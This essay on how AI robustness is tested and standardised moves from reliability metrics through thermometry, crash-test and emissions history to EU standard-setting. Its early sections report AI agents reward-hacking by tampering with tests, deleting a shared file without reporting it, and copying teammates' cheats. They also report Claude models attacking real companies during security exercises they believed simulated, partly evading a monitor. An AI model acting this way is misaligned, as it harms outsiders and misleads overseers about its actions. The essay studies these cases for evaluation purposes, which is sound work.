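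Each of their robustness scores is accuracy in changed conditions divided by accuracy in normal conditions, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% gets 0.9, while one that stays at 40% gets 1, so the ratio favours the worse agent, as ISO/IEC's rule on drops can. Rabanser and colleagues partly avoid this by reporting accuracy separately. They also leave safety violations out of the overall score, since a good average could hide a rare disaster.

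### Cheating across scenarios

For many agents, robustness should mean more than reliably completing the task. An agent might pass a software test by tampering with the test, a kind of cheating called reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the safety-testing company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often this happens on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

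Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. According to Faisal, the scenarios covered 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The average was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal gives a figure of 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

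This is a sensible way to test a behaviour that has no single right output. The tester fixes what the agent must not do and varies the situation. But the average does not show how the behaviour varies between scenarios. A rate of 8% could mean that a model cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the others. For a company whose work resembled one of those two, the result for each scenario would matter more than the average.

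The scenarios also have to include the influences an agent will meet in use, such as other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. The effect carried over to a different problem with no record of earlier attempts, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a team.

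How often an agent cheats on a test can also depend on its instructions. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis reports on 22 models that attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Stricter instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though they appeared to increase it for four models. Each model tried each task only once under each set of instructions, so the findings about single models are uncertain. But the gap between 41.5% and 26.1% is large enough to show that testers have to check what an agent did as well as its score.

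### When the simulation was real

In 2026 the difference between a test and actual use led to real attacks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. In these exercises, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises and left them online. The cases involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

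The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where 15 systems installed it, and used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

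The models kept pursuing their task when they moved from a simulated network to the real internet, where they should have changed their behaviour. Most definitions of robustness would miss this problem. The models were robust if the target is persistence at the task, but the same runs were failures if the target is avoiding harm to outsiders. A test of stability alone would therefore reward the behaviour that caused the damage.

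Ordinary testing would probably not have found the problem. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, which comprised six runs. At that rate, more than 99% of random samples of 150 transcripts would include none of these runs. Testers therefore build scenarios that provoke the behaviour. In Anthropic's replication, an automated tester gave models an impossible exercise, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%.

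Those percentages do not predict how often the models would do harm in use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke harm and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise. The replication also differed from the incidents, most importantly in that its situation was not real. In every harmful run, the model had said that the situation was fake in some way, and this time it was right. A tester cannot responsibly let a model attack real companies to see whether it would stop, so tests of how models treat the real world mostly have to use imitations. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or more recklessly if it decides that nothing is at stake.

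Anthropic suspects that training contributes to the problem. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure about its surroundings may be inclined to conclude that they are simulated too. That would be an unusual distribution shift, from a setting where mistakes have no real consequences to one where they do.

A similar failure occurred without the misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate exercise in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

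Developers also cannot assume that a monitor will catch what the tests miss. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors would have flagged Mythos 5's actions in the first set of incidents. It flagged about 1% of them when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Another type of monitor, which Anthropic had built to detect attempts to leave a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably. The difference suggests that developers who rely on a monitor need to test its robustness too, including against mistaken arguments from the model it watches.

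### Who is writing test guidance?

Several public and industry bodies are working on guidance for testing general-purpose systems. They include NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ISO/IEC's SC 42, the consortium MLCommons, and the EU through its code of practice for general-purpose models. NIST's risk framework doesn't specify the circumstances in which a robust system should maintain its performance, and SC 42's documents on red teaming and text generation were still at an early stage in June 2026.

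NIST has also looked for cheating in tests of agents. Kouremetis reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark called Cybench, whereas in his own study 37.1% of all passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. These figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of all logs and the second is a share of passes only. Two auditors would also need the same definition of cheating to get comparable figures, which test guidance could supply.

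*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a more detailed procedure. Testers would repeat runs, doing more where results vary or mistakes would be serious. They would report success, consistency, robustness to specified changes and compliance with rules, along with how often the agent attempted something forbidden and how quickly it returned to a safe state. They would set minimum results before the runs began and keep the results separate instead of combining them into one score, so that consistency could not make up for inaccuracy. The procedure is not a standard, and an airline or a bank would still need to choose which changes to test and what minimums to set.

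### A new concept or better scenarios?

Sifakis argues that behaviour alone cannot establish that an agent is trustworthy, because it also matters how the agent uses its knowledge to make decisions and whether it can understand and take account of the norms that apply to it. If he is right, robustness would have to cover an agent's reasoning as well as its behaviour.

The cybersecurity incidents give this view some support. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both attacked real targets, so a record of their actions alone would put them in the same category. But they reasoned differently, and different evidence changed their behaviour. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that the attack was unauthorised. Stronger evidence that the surroundings were real made little difference to Mythos 5 until that evidence was unambiguous.

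However, Anthropic discovered these differences largely by testing behaviour. Its researchers returned to a point in the original run, changed the evidence in front of the model and looked at what it did next. Freiesleben and Grote's four-part account already describes this kind of test, in which researchers set a modifier to a chosen value and measure how the target responds. Anthropic needed a new scenario rather than a new concept, because it had never tested a security exercise that combined mixed signals about whether it was real with no permitted solution. It has since added one.

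Better scenarios also have a limit, because Anthropic knew to add this one only after the incidents. The company describes building tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use as an open research problem. A new concept of robustness would help if it let testers predict behaviour in situations that no scenario covers. Rabanser and colleagues do not claim to offer such a concept. They present their measures as a working tool for comparing agents while the theory develops, and point out that software reliability engineering also began with measurement, before its formal frameworks matured.

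The case for better scenarios seems stronger for agents with narrow jobs. The airline can draw 300 requests at random from last year's records. If its agent handles them all without a serious error, the airline can say with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below about 1% for similar requests. The developer of a general-purpose model could sample past conversations in the same way. But customers keep connecting such models to new tools and giving them new work, and a random sample of 300 conversations would almost certainly not include a 30-hour security exercise with an internet connection that nobody had noticed.

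## Does it help to write a standard before the concept is settled?

Rabanser and colleagues measure the reliability of agents without waiting for a finished theory. Committees that write robustness standards now are taking a similar risk, but with more at stake, because a company may gain legal protection from the standard. Scientists, insurers and legislators took comparable risks when they began measuring temperature, car crash safety and exhaust emissions. Some of the resulting tests helped people understand what they were measuring, while others gave buyers false confidence for years.

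### The argument for starting early

The argument has three premises:

1. Buyers and regulators need comparable evidence now.
2. People can agree on a test method without agreeing on a theory of what it measures.
3. Using the test improves the concept.

Companies need evidence that their AI systems are robust, because a provider that breaches its duties under the AI Act may face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, 2026). They will therefore test for robustness in some way whether or not a standard exists. Their tests currently differ in the changes they apply, the severity of those changes, the data, the metrics and the pass criteria, so a buyer can rarely compare two results. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally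 that much AI evaluation relies on ad hoc metrics with no coherent theory behind them.

This is a reason to want common evidence, but it doesn't justify accepting just any common test. A single misleading score could do more harm than several incompatible ones, because buyers would have less reason to doubt it.

People could also plausibly agree on a method without agreeing on a theory. Two hospitals could agree to test a classifier on 500 X-rays from each of ten outside sites and publish every score, even if they disagreed about what "robust" should cover. The claim that testing would then improve the concept is more surprising. The best evidence for it comes from the history of the thermometer, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

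### How thermometers came before temperature

A thermometer needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature and so can anchor its scale. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman used private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists more than twenty proposals from the period, including these:

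| Proposer | Date | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctorius | About 1600 | Snow and a candle flame |
| Joachim Dalencé | 1688 | Freezing water and melting butter, or ice and deep cellars |
| Isaac Newton | 1701 | Melting snow and the heat of blood |
| John Fowler | About 1727 | Freezing water and the hottest water a still hand could bear |
| Anders Celsius | By 1741 | Melting ice and boiling water |

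In the 1770s, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in their readings for boiling water, which had looked like a good choice of fixed point. The Royal Society of London appointed a committee in 1776 to resolve the discrepancy. Its members knew that the boiling point varied with air pressure, so they recommended a standard pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury. They also told makers to put the whole thermometer either in the boiling water or in the steam above it.

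Nobody on the committee could have explained boiling correctly. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc had spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, and found that the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100.0°C in a metal one. Steam gave much steadier readings, but scientists disagreed about why. In the 1880s, John Aitken finally showed that steam, too, could cool below its usual temperature without condensing if the air contained no dust, so the steam point had seemed fixed for a century because ordinary air is dusty.

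So the committee's instructions worked for reasons its members did not know. This strongly supports the second premise, and Henri Victor Regnault's nineteenth-century experiments add further support. Thermometers filled with different substances disagree between the fixed points, and it seems impossible to tell which is right without already having a correct thermometer. Regnault asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that mercury thermometers made with different glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. This gave Regnault a good reason to prefer air thermometers, although it did not prove that they were correct.

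Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People originally judged heat by touch. They trusted the earliest instruments, which showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, because these mostly agreed with touch. People then used the instruments to discover that touch could be wrong. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, scientists could not answer what temperature is and how to measure it independently, and they refined their answers to both together.

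A standards committee could use Regnault's method. Before adopting a robustness test, it could have two laboratories run the test on the same twenty classifiers, with each laboratory using its own random sample of hospitals. If the laboratories ranked the classifiers very differently, the test would be a poor basis for a standard, whatever anyone thought robustness was.

### Where the analogy fails

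Some AI researchers appeal to this history. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites Chang and says that researchers could in principle build scales for cognitive capabilities as scientists did for length and temperature. There are at least four reasons to be cautious about doing the same for robustness.

Robustness may not be one quantity. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt call ideas such as poverty "Ballung concepts" because they have fuzzy boundaries and too many aspects to measure on a single scale. The usual remedy is to report several indicators or use different measures for different purposes. Thermometer readings converged as the instruments improved, but results from different robustness tests often don't, as Bell and colleagues found with tests for shortcuts. A committee can still standardise each test, but it should not expect to combine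 the results into one number.

The early tests may also reach their limits before there is a theory to replace them. Thomas Kuhn argued that in physics and chemistry, accepted theories usually come before the measurements that could test them. When the chemist John Dalton proposed that elements combine in whole-number proportions, some of the best measurements contradicted him, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming he was right. Temperature partly fits this pattern, since the modern scale comes from William Thomson's work on the theory of heat engines. There is no comparable theory of robustness on unfamiliar data. Kuhn's argument is a stronger objection to the claim that testing improves a concept than to the claim that a shared method is useful, because thermometers were useful long before Thomson.

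The first makers of temperature instruments could rely on people usually agreeing about which of two things felt hotter. People would probably also agree that a classifier that loses 20 points at a new hospital is less robust than one that loses two. They agree much less about how robust agents are, such as the Anthropic models that attacked real organisations during security exercises.

The most serious difference is that companies redesign their products once they know the test, while water boils the same way whichever fixed point a committee chooses. Following the Royal Society also gave thermometer makers no legal protection, so scientists were free to replace a poor fixed point when they found a better one. The best precedents for these problems come from cars.

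### Crash tests and the untested side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which a car travels at 40 miles per hour into a rigid barrier that overlaps only 25% of its width, as if one front corner had hit a tree. The impact misses most of the structure that protects people in an ordinary head-on crash. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that about 10% of vehicles were rated good at first, while 40% were rated poor.

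Manufacturers responded quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap*, 13 of them changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. Some makers strengthened the passenger compartment, extended the bumper or lengthened the side airbags. Two-thirds of 2017 models rated good, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017).

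But IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because cars don't always carry a passenger. It then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating on the driver's side. The Day's *Passenger side protection added to IIHS safety qualifications* gives the results: one good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. Some makers had strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that from the 2018 model year, a car also needed a good or acceptable result on the passenger's side to win the institute's top award, a requirement that three of the seven SUVs would have failed.

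Seven vehicles are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a good rating for one side was unreliable evidence about the other. They do not show that IIHS should have waited to introduce the test, since drivers were better protected within a few years. Automakers designed vehicles to do well on the test, which did a lot of good once IIHS extended it to both sides. Virtually every vehicle the institute tests now earns a good rating on both.

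Anyone could see what the IIHS test left out, because a car has two sides and the missing test was the same test run on the other side. A committee on AI that listed blur, noise and poor contrast would have no such obvious place to look for what it had missed. With both the sepsis model that failed at Michigan and the cyber exercise that turned out to be online, the gap became apparent only after hospitals or developers had relied on the system.

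### Emissions in the laboratory and on the road

European regulators had more trouble with exhaust emissions. For years they approved cars using a laboratory test of about 20 minutes, with the same speeds and gentle accelerations every time. Between 2000 and 2014, the EU cut the nitrogen oxide limit for new diesel cars from 500 milligrams per kilometre to 80. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, measured modern diesel cars on real roads and found that they emitted about seven times the newest limit on average. That is roughly 560 milligrams per kilometre, more than the 2000 limit allowed in the laboratory test.

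The same group estimated that new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. Little of this gap required fraud, because makers could prepare a car for the test within the rules, for instance with favourable tyres, and design engines to do well at the speeds in the test cycle. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had gone further and installed software that detected the test and cut nitrogen oxide emissions only during testing.

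From September 2017, new models also had to pass a test on ordinary roads with a portable analyser attached. Regulators first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams, and later cut this to 1.43 times, or 114. Diesel models approved under these rules emitted far less on the road than their predecessors. Traffic, hills and weather vary between drives, so carmakers can no longer design for a single known sequence.

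This precedent weakens the case for early standards more than the crash tests do. Regulators kept lowering the limit while the test behind it became less and less informative. They were slow to change the test because the legal limit, the test and the industry's designs all depended on each other. A European robustness standard with a presumption of conformity could become hard to change in the same way, especially as the committee has already taken years to produce a first draft.

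### Specification overfitting

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar problem. It distinguishes a system's main task, such as diagnosing pneumonia, from extra requirements, such as robustness, which developers turn into metrics. Specification overfitting occurs when a developer improves one of these metrics and the system gets worse at its main task or on other requirements.

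Suppose a standard tests pneumonia classifiers on blurred images, and a developer adds many blurred images to the training data. These error rates are invented:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | 20% | 9% |
| Ordinary images, home hospital | 8% | 8% |
| Ordinary images, second hospital | 12% | 17% |

A report with only the first two rows would suggest a clear improvement, but a buyer at the second hospital would get a worse product than before.

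The two car precedents show a milder failure. The tested result improved while the rest lagged behind, so the test became a worse guide to what buyers cared about. Nobody has shown that passengers became less safe when makers strengthened the driver's side, or that engineers made road emissions worse by designing for the laboratory. The failure can mislead buyers even if no metric gets worse, and a check for specification overfitting would miss it unless someone also measured the neglected part.

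The paper also reviews 74 much-cited studies from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured an extra requirement, most often robustness. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve the metric, and 46 of those 62 included some check on other requirements or a closer look at the main task. But only two of the 74 did both thoroughly, only 30 discussed the scope or limits of their metric or method, and 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the metric. Highly cited studies may not be representative, but there is no obvious reason to think that less influential work is more careful.

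One of the studies, HateCheck, presents a test suite for systems that detect hate speech, covering 29 kinds of hateful and harmless text. The study warns that a good result shows only that a system lacks the particular weaknesses tested for, and that broader claims would be a misuse. Companies may still make such claims in their advertising.

The paper applies this worry to the AI Act. In its reading, the Act assumes without saying so that some metric accurately measures each requirement, and that changing a system to satisfy a metric will not harm its overall performance. This reading is a little unfair, because the Act acknowledges that benchmarks are lacking and requires accuracy as well as robustness, so a provider could not freely sacrifice one for the other. But the paper reasonably argues that people harmed by a system would find it much harder to establish liability if the system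 complied with a harmonised standard. The system's pass could then count against them in court even if the test had never covered the failure that injured them.

The history of ImageNet-C, a widely used robustness test for image classifiers, supports both sides. Hendrycks and Dietterich published it in 2018, with 75 artificial corruptions of ordinary photographs, partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". Two years later, Schneider and colleagues argued that it underestimates robustness in many applications because it treats every corrupted image as unexpected. A blurry hospital scanner produces the same blur every day, and a system could adjust to it. The shared test thus helped researchers notice the difference between unexpected and recurring corruptions, which they had overlooked, as we would expect from the argument from thermometry. But if a law had required the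 original version, providers might still have to design for it.

The paper recommends holding out some metrics in evaluations, so that developers optimise for one set and evaluators judge the system on another. The passenger-side crash test worked this way the first time, because carmakers had not designed for it, but it could do so only once.

### Layered standards and a living repository

Tamponi and colleagues propose a structure that would be easier to revise. A horizontal standard would fix shared principles and terms. Domain-specific standards would list the relevant perturbations, their causes and possible remedies, organised by use, data and model type. A standard for medical imaging might list changes of scanner, patient size and radiation dose, while one for text would cover typos, substituted words and changes of style. The European standards organisations would also maintain an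 online repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, along with their limitations. Providers could suggest new methods and share experience without waiting for the next edition of a standard.

This is the strongest proposal on entrenchment. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, and a repository could list a test as weak as soon as someone discovered the weakness. But the presumption of conformity would cover only the cited standard, while providers' contributions to the repository would be merely informative. A provider that followed last year's cited test would keep the presumption even if the repository now listed that test as weak. Giving the repository legal force would solve this, but each change would then presumably need the Commission's approval, which would make updates much slower.

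The proposal does less to stop tests from becoming targets. Providers would choose from a range of published options, so they could try several and report the one that suited them. The domain standards would at least make this harder by naming perturbations that every provider in a field had to consider.

Detailed lists should also help buyers see what a pass covers. But Tamponi and colleagues want the list for each domain to be exhaustive, even though they accept that nobody can identify every risk. A hospital that believed its list was exhaustive might trust a certificate more than it should, so it would be safer to label the list as incomplete.

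The layered approach would also need many more specialists, and the committee has struggled to write one horizontal standard on robustness. Repositories need upkeep too. Tamponi and colleagues cite the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI as a possible model, but describe it as out of date.

### Forty-four requirements for an audit

Owotogbe and colleagues ask what a robustness audit should contain and leave the choice of test open. They distinguish a test, which produces evidence about a system's behaviour, from an audit, which judges whether the evidence supports a specific claim. They call their results "meta-requirements" because the requirements apply to any auditing method.

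They derived the list in two stages. They began with 2,890 records from three academic databases and Google Scholar, read 606 papers in full and kept 74 that were relevant and well documented. They built 43 requirements from passages in these papers. In July and August 2026 they invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate each requirement from 1 to 5, and kept 128 usable responses. About 81% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Two respondents pointed out that the list neglected outside suppliers, and a requirement covering them became the 44th.

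An auditor who followed the list for the pneumonia classifier would have to do the following, among other things:

- state the exact claim, the parts of the system it covers, the changes it must withstand and any exclusions
- check that the test data cover the relevant patients, scanners and unusual cases
- look for causes of failure such as shortcuts
- arrange an independent review with enough access to the system
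- report limitations, including anything a supplier would not disclose
- reassess the claim when the data, the model or the conditions change

Most of this is sensible, and it addresses the danger that people will read a pass as a guarantee, since the conclusion would apply only to the conditions tested and only until something important changed. Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards bodies to set common rules for supporting a claim of robustness instead of requiring a single test, metric or threshold. A committee could write such rules now because they don't depend on a settled definition.

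The survey is weak evidence that the list is the right one. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. More than half were aged 18 to 24. Only 8% of those invited replied, and they may have been the keenest on auditing. Agreement with the 43 requirements ranged only from 72% to 88%, perhaps because few people object to better data or clearer reports. Asking respondents which ten requirements they would keep on a small budget would have been more informative.

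Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the list improves a real audit, or that two auditors who use it would reach similar conclusions. Until someone does, the list gives buyers only part of the comparable evidence that was the reason to write a standard early. Two suppliers could meet every requirement with different tests, leaving a hospital with two careful reports it could not compare. The list calls for standardised metrics where they exist, but someone still has to write the missing ones.

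It could also create a new target, because a company can learn to write the documents an auditor expects without improving its product. This is close to what Tamponi and colleagues call superficial compliance. Satisfying an auditor this way would be harder if the rules required some tests chosen by the auditor.

### Disclosure without a pass mark

A standard could also specify how to test and what to publish, and leave others to decide whether the result is good enough. The ISO/IEC draft and UL 4600 partly follow this approach, since neither fixes a limit. Similarly, the Royal Society's committee told thermometer makers in 1776 how to mark a scale, but did not set acceptable temperatures. The thermometry precedent therefore supports early measurement standards much more than early limits.

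If a standard sets no pass mark, buyers have no certificate to mistake for a guarantee. A committee could also replace a poor test without suddenly making products illegal, so fewer companies would have reason to resist the change.

But publishing results is enough to create a target. IIHS can only publish ratings and give awards, not keep a car off the market, yet some makers strengthened only the side it tested. If hospitals compared classifiers by their published scores on blurred images, developers would train for blur whether or not the law set a limit. In both car precedents, it helped to test something that makers had not been able to prepare for as precisely, either the other side of the car or an ordinary road.

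A disclosure standard could require every supplier to report results on a small set of common tests, so that buyers could compare products. An independent laboratory would then test the same version of each product on hospitals or scenarios the supplier had not seen, and publish those results next to the supplier's own. If a classifier lost 2 points on the common tests and 12 on the laboratory's, the hospital would know to ask why, and the committee would have a reason to revise the common tests. The laboratory would need funding for new test material each year, because suppliers would learn from the published results.

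## Who decides how robust is robust enough?

Even complete and honest test results do not show whether a product is good enough to use. Someone has to set a limit, which means deciding how much harm is acceptable and who may suffer it. If JTC 21 puts a limit in its robustness standard, the national standards bodies that approve the text will have made that decision; otherwise, each provider will make it.

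### Two limits, opposite verdicts

Suppose two pneumonia classifiers each find 90% of pneumonia cases at their home hospital, whatever other illnesses the patients have. A tester then runs both at a second hospital on 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 of whom also have chronic lung disease. These results are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found among the 100 with chronic lung disease | 70 (70%) | 84 (84%) |
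| Cases found among the other 900 | 801 (89%) | 774 (86%) |
| Cases found in all | 871 (87.1%) | 858 (85.8%) |
| Average drop | 2.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Largest drop in either group | 20 points | 6 points |

A passes and B fails if the standard limits the average drop to 3 points, but the results reverse if it instead limits the drop in each group to 10 points.

A misses 129 patients and B misses 142, so a hospital that wants to miss as few patients as possible will choose A. B would find 14 more of the patients with chronic lung disease but miss 27 more of the others. Many people would still prefer B, because the patients who gain are the ones A serves worst.

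Facts can narrow the choice. If a missed diagnosis were three times as likely to kill a patient with chronic lung disease as any other patient, B would save more lives, since 14 × 3 is more than 27. If it were only 1.5 times as likely, A would save more. But a hospital could accept the second figure and still refuse to buy A because it works so much worse for one group.

Someone also has to decide how strict the limit should be. A strict limit keeps weak products away from patients, but a hospital with no radiologist at night might be better off with a weak classifier than with none. Someone has to choose the groups as well. If a tester checks 20 groups of 100 patients each, a classifier with a true detection rate of 87% in every group will, by chance, score only about 81% on average in its worst group. A worst-group limit therefore needs large samples or a short list of groups, and it doesn't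 protect any group left off the list.

One answer is that experts should measure these trade-offs and someone accountable to the public should make the choice. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer body ANEC says that standardisation should be a technical tool that follows political decisions. *For a standardisation governance act* (BEUC, 2024), a paper from a federation of consumer organisations, proposes that EU law list subjects that standards may not settle, such as the definition of ethical values.

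Legislators have not made the political decision. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but does not specify whether the average or the worst-served group counts. The question could also be left out of both relevant standards. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that a separate draft on bias, prEN 18283, went out for public comment in October. The experts on robustness might leave differences between groups to the bias standard, while the drafters of the bias standard might expect the robustness standard to cover what happens when a system is used in a different hospital.

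### Who drafts and who votes

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies and write the drafts in working groups. More than 160 people attended its plenary meeting in Stavanger in May 2025, according to ETUC, the trade union confederation. But only the 34 national bodies in CEN and CENELEC vote. A draft needs support from enough countries, representing a large enough share of the population.

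| Who | Part in the work | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| National standards bodies | Appoint experts and decide on drafts | Yes |
| Experts from companies, universities, authorities and civil society | Write the drafts | Only by persuading a national body |
| EU-level bodies for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment | Observe the committee, help write drafts, give formal opinions | No |
| European Commission | Seven officials observe and advise | No |

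The EU-level bodies are Small Business Standards, ANEC, ETUC and the environmental coalition ECOS. CEN-CENELEC's slides *Annex III Organizations* (2026), named after an annex to the EU's standardisation regulation (not the AI Act), explain their rights. They can read working documents, join any working group, and declare a draft favourable or unfavourable. Voters see this opinion, but it does not affect the result.

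In its part of the slides, ETUC calls the right of opinion "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". To change a result, ETUC would have to persuade national bodies, and it does not have 34 experts to send to them. It has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards and about 14 to 17 experts on committees covering subjects from face masks to wind turbines. ETUC calls the system "pay to play". Unlike a company, a union can't recover the cost of helping to write a standard by selling products that comply with it.

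Public money makes up some of the difference. The European Commission reports average yearly grants of €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC, for work on all kinds of standards. In JTC 21, Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management and ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly just follows the work.

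It is harder to establish how many of the experts work for large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, claims that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission responds by citing a JTC 21 questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

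That reply is weaker than it looks, because it gives one combined share, with no separate figures for companies, researchers, unions or civil society, and an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. If 55 of every 100 experts counted as non-industry but 20 of those 55 consulted for AI companies, 65 of the 100 would have a commercial link to the industry. Outsiders cannot check either claim, because the full results are on a restricted platform, the committee's membership list does not record employers, and the Commission holds no official statistics.

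### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission has a duty to ensure that committees write them openly and accountably. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, ensure that consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

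The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and review the results, but pointed out that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. It rejected the expert-group model because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

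This is a good reason not to ban interested experts, but it doesn't justify keeping their interests secret, since an engineer can help write a robustness test while the public knows who employs them. The Commission objected that the effect of disclosure on CEN-CENELEC's business model would first have to be assessed, and that releasing preparatory documents such as minutes would harm the two organisations' commercial interests. It also argued that the public's right of access to EU law does not extend to such documents.

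Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The headline of the European Ombudsman's 27 November announcement was about the request for transparency, not the finding in the Commission's favour. Corporate Europe Observatory lost its formal case but gained support for part of what it wanted, though the Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission.

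### Free access, but only at the end

CEN and CENELEC control the copyright in their standards, which their national members sell. A patient who wanted to know which limit a classifier had met might therefore have to buy the standard.

The EU Court of Justice limited this practice on 5 March 2024 in case C-588/21 P, brought by the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. They had asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court ruled that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

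The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it cites them in the Official Journal. It argues that a draft has no legal effects before then, so no overriding public interest justifies releasing it or the minutes behind it. The Court did not settle that point. Anjinho observed in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, that the judges took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

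The ruling already affects one AI standard, the quality-management standard. According to Napolitano, the Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, the first for the AI Act. As the Commission itself reads the ruling, it must now disclose the standard's text to anyone who asks.

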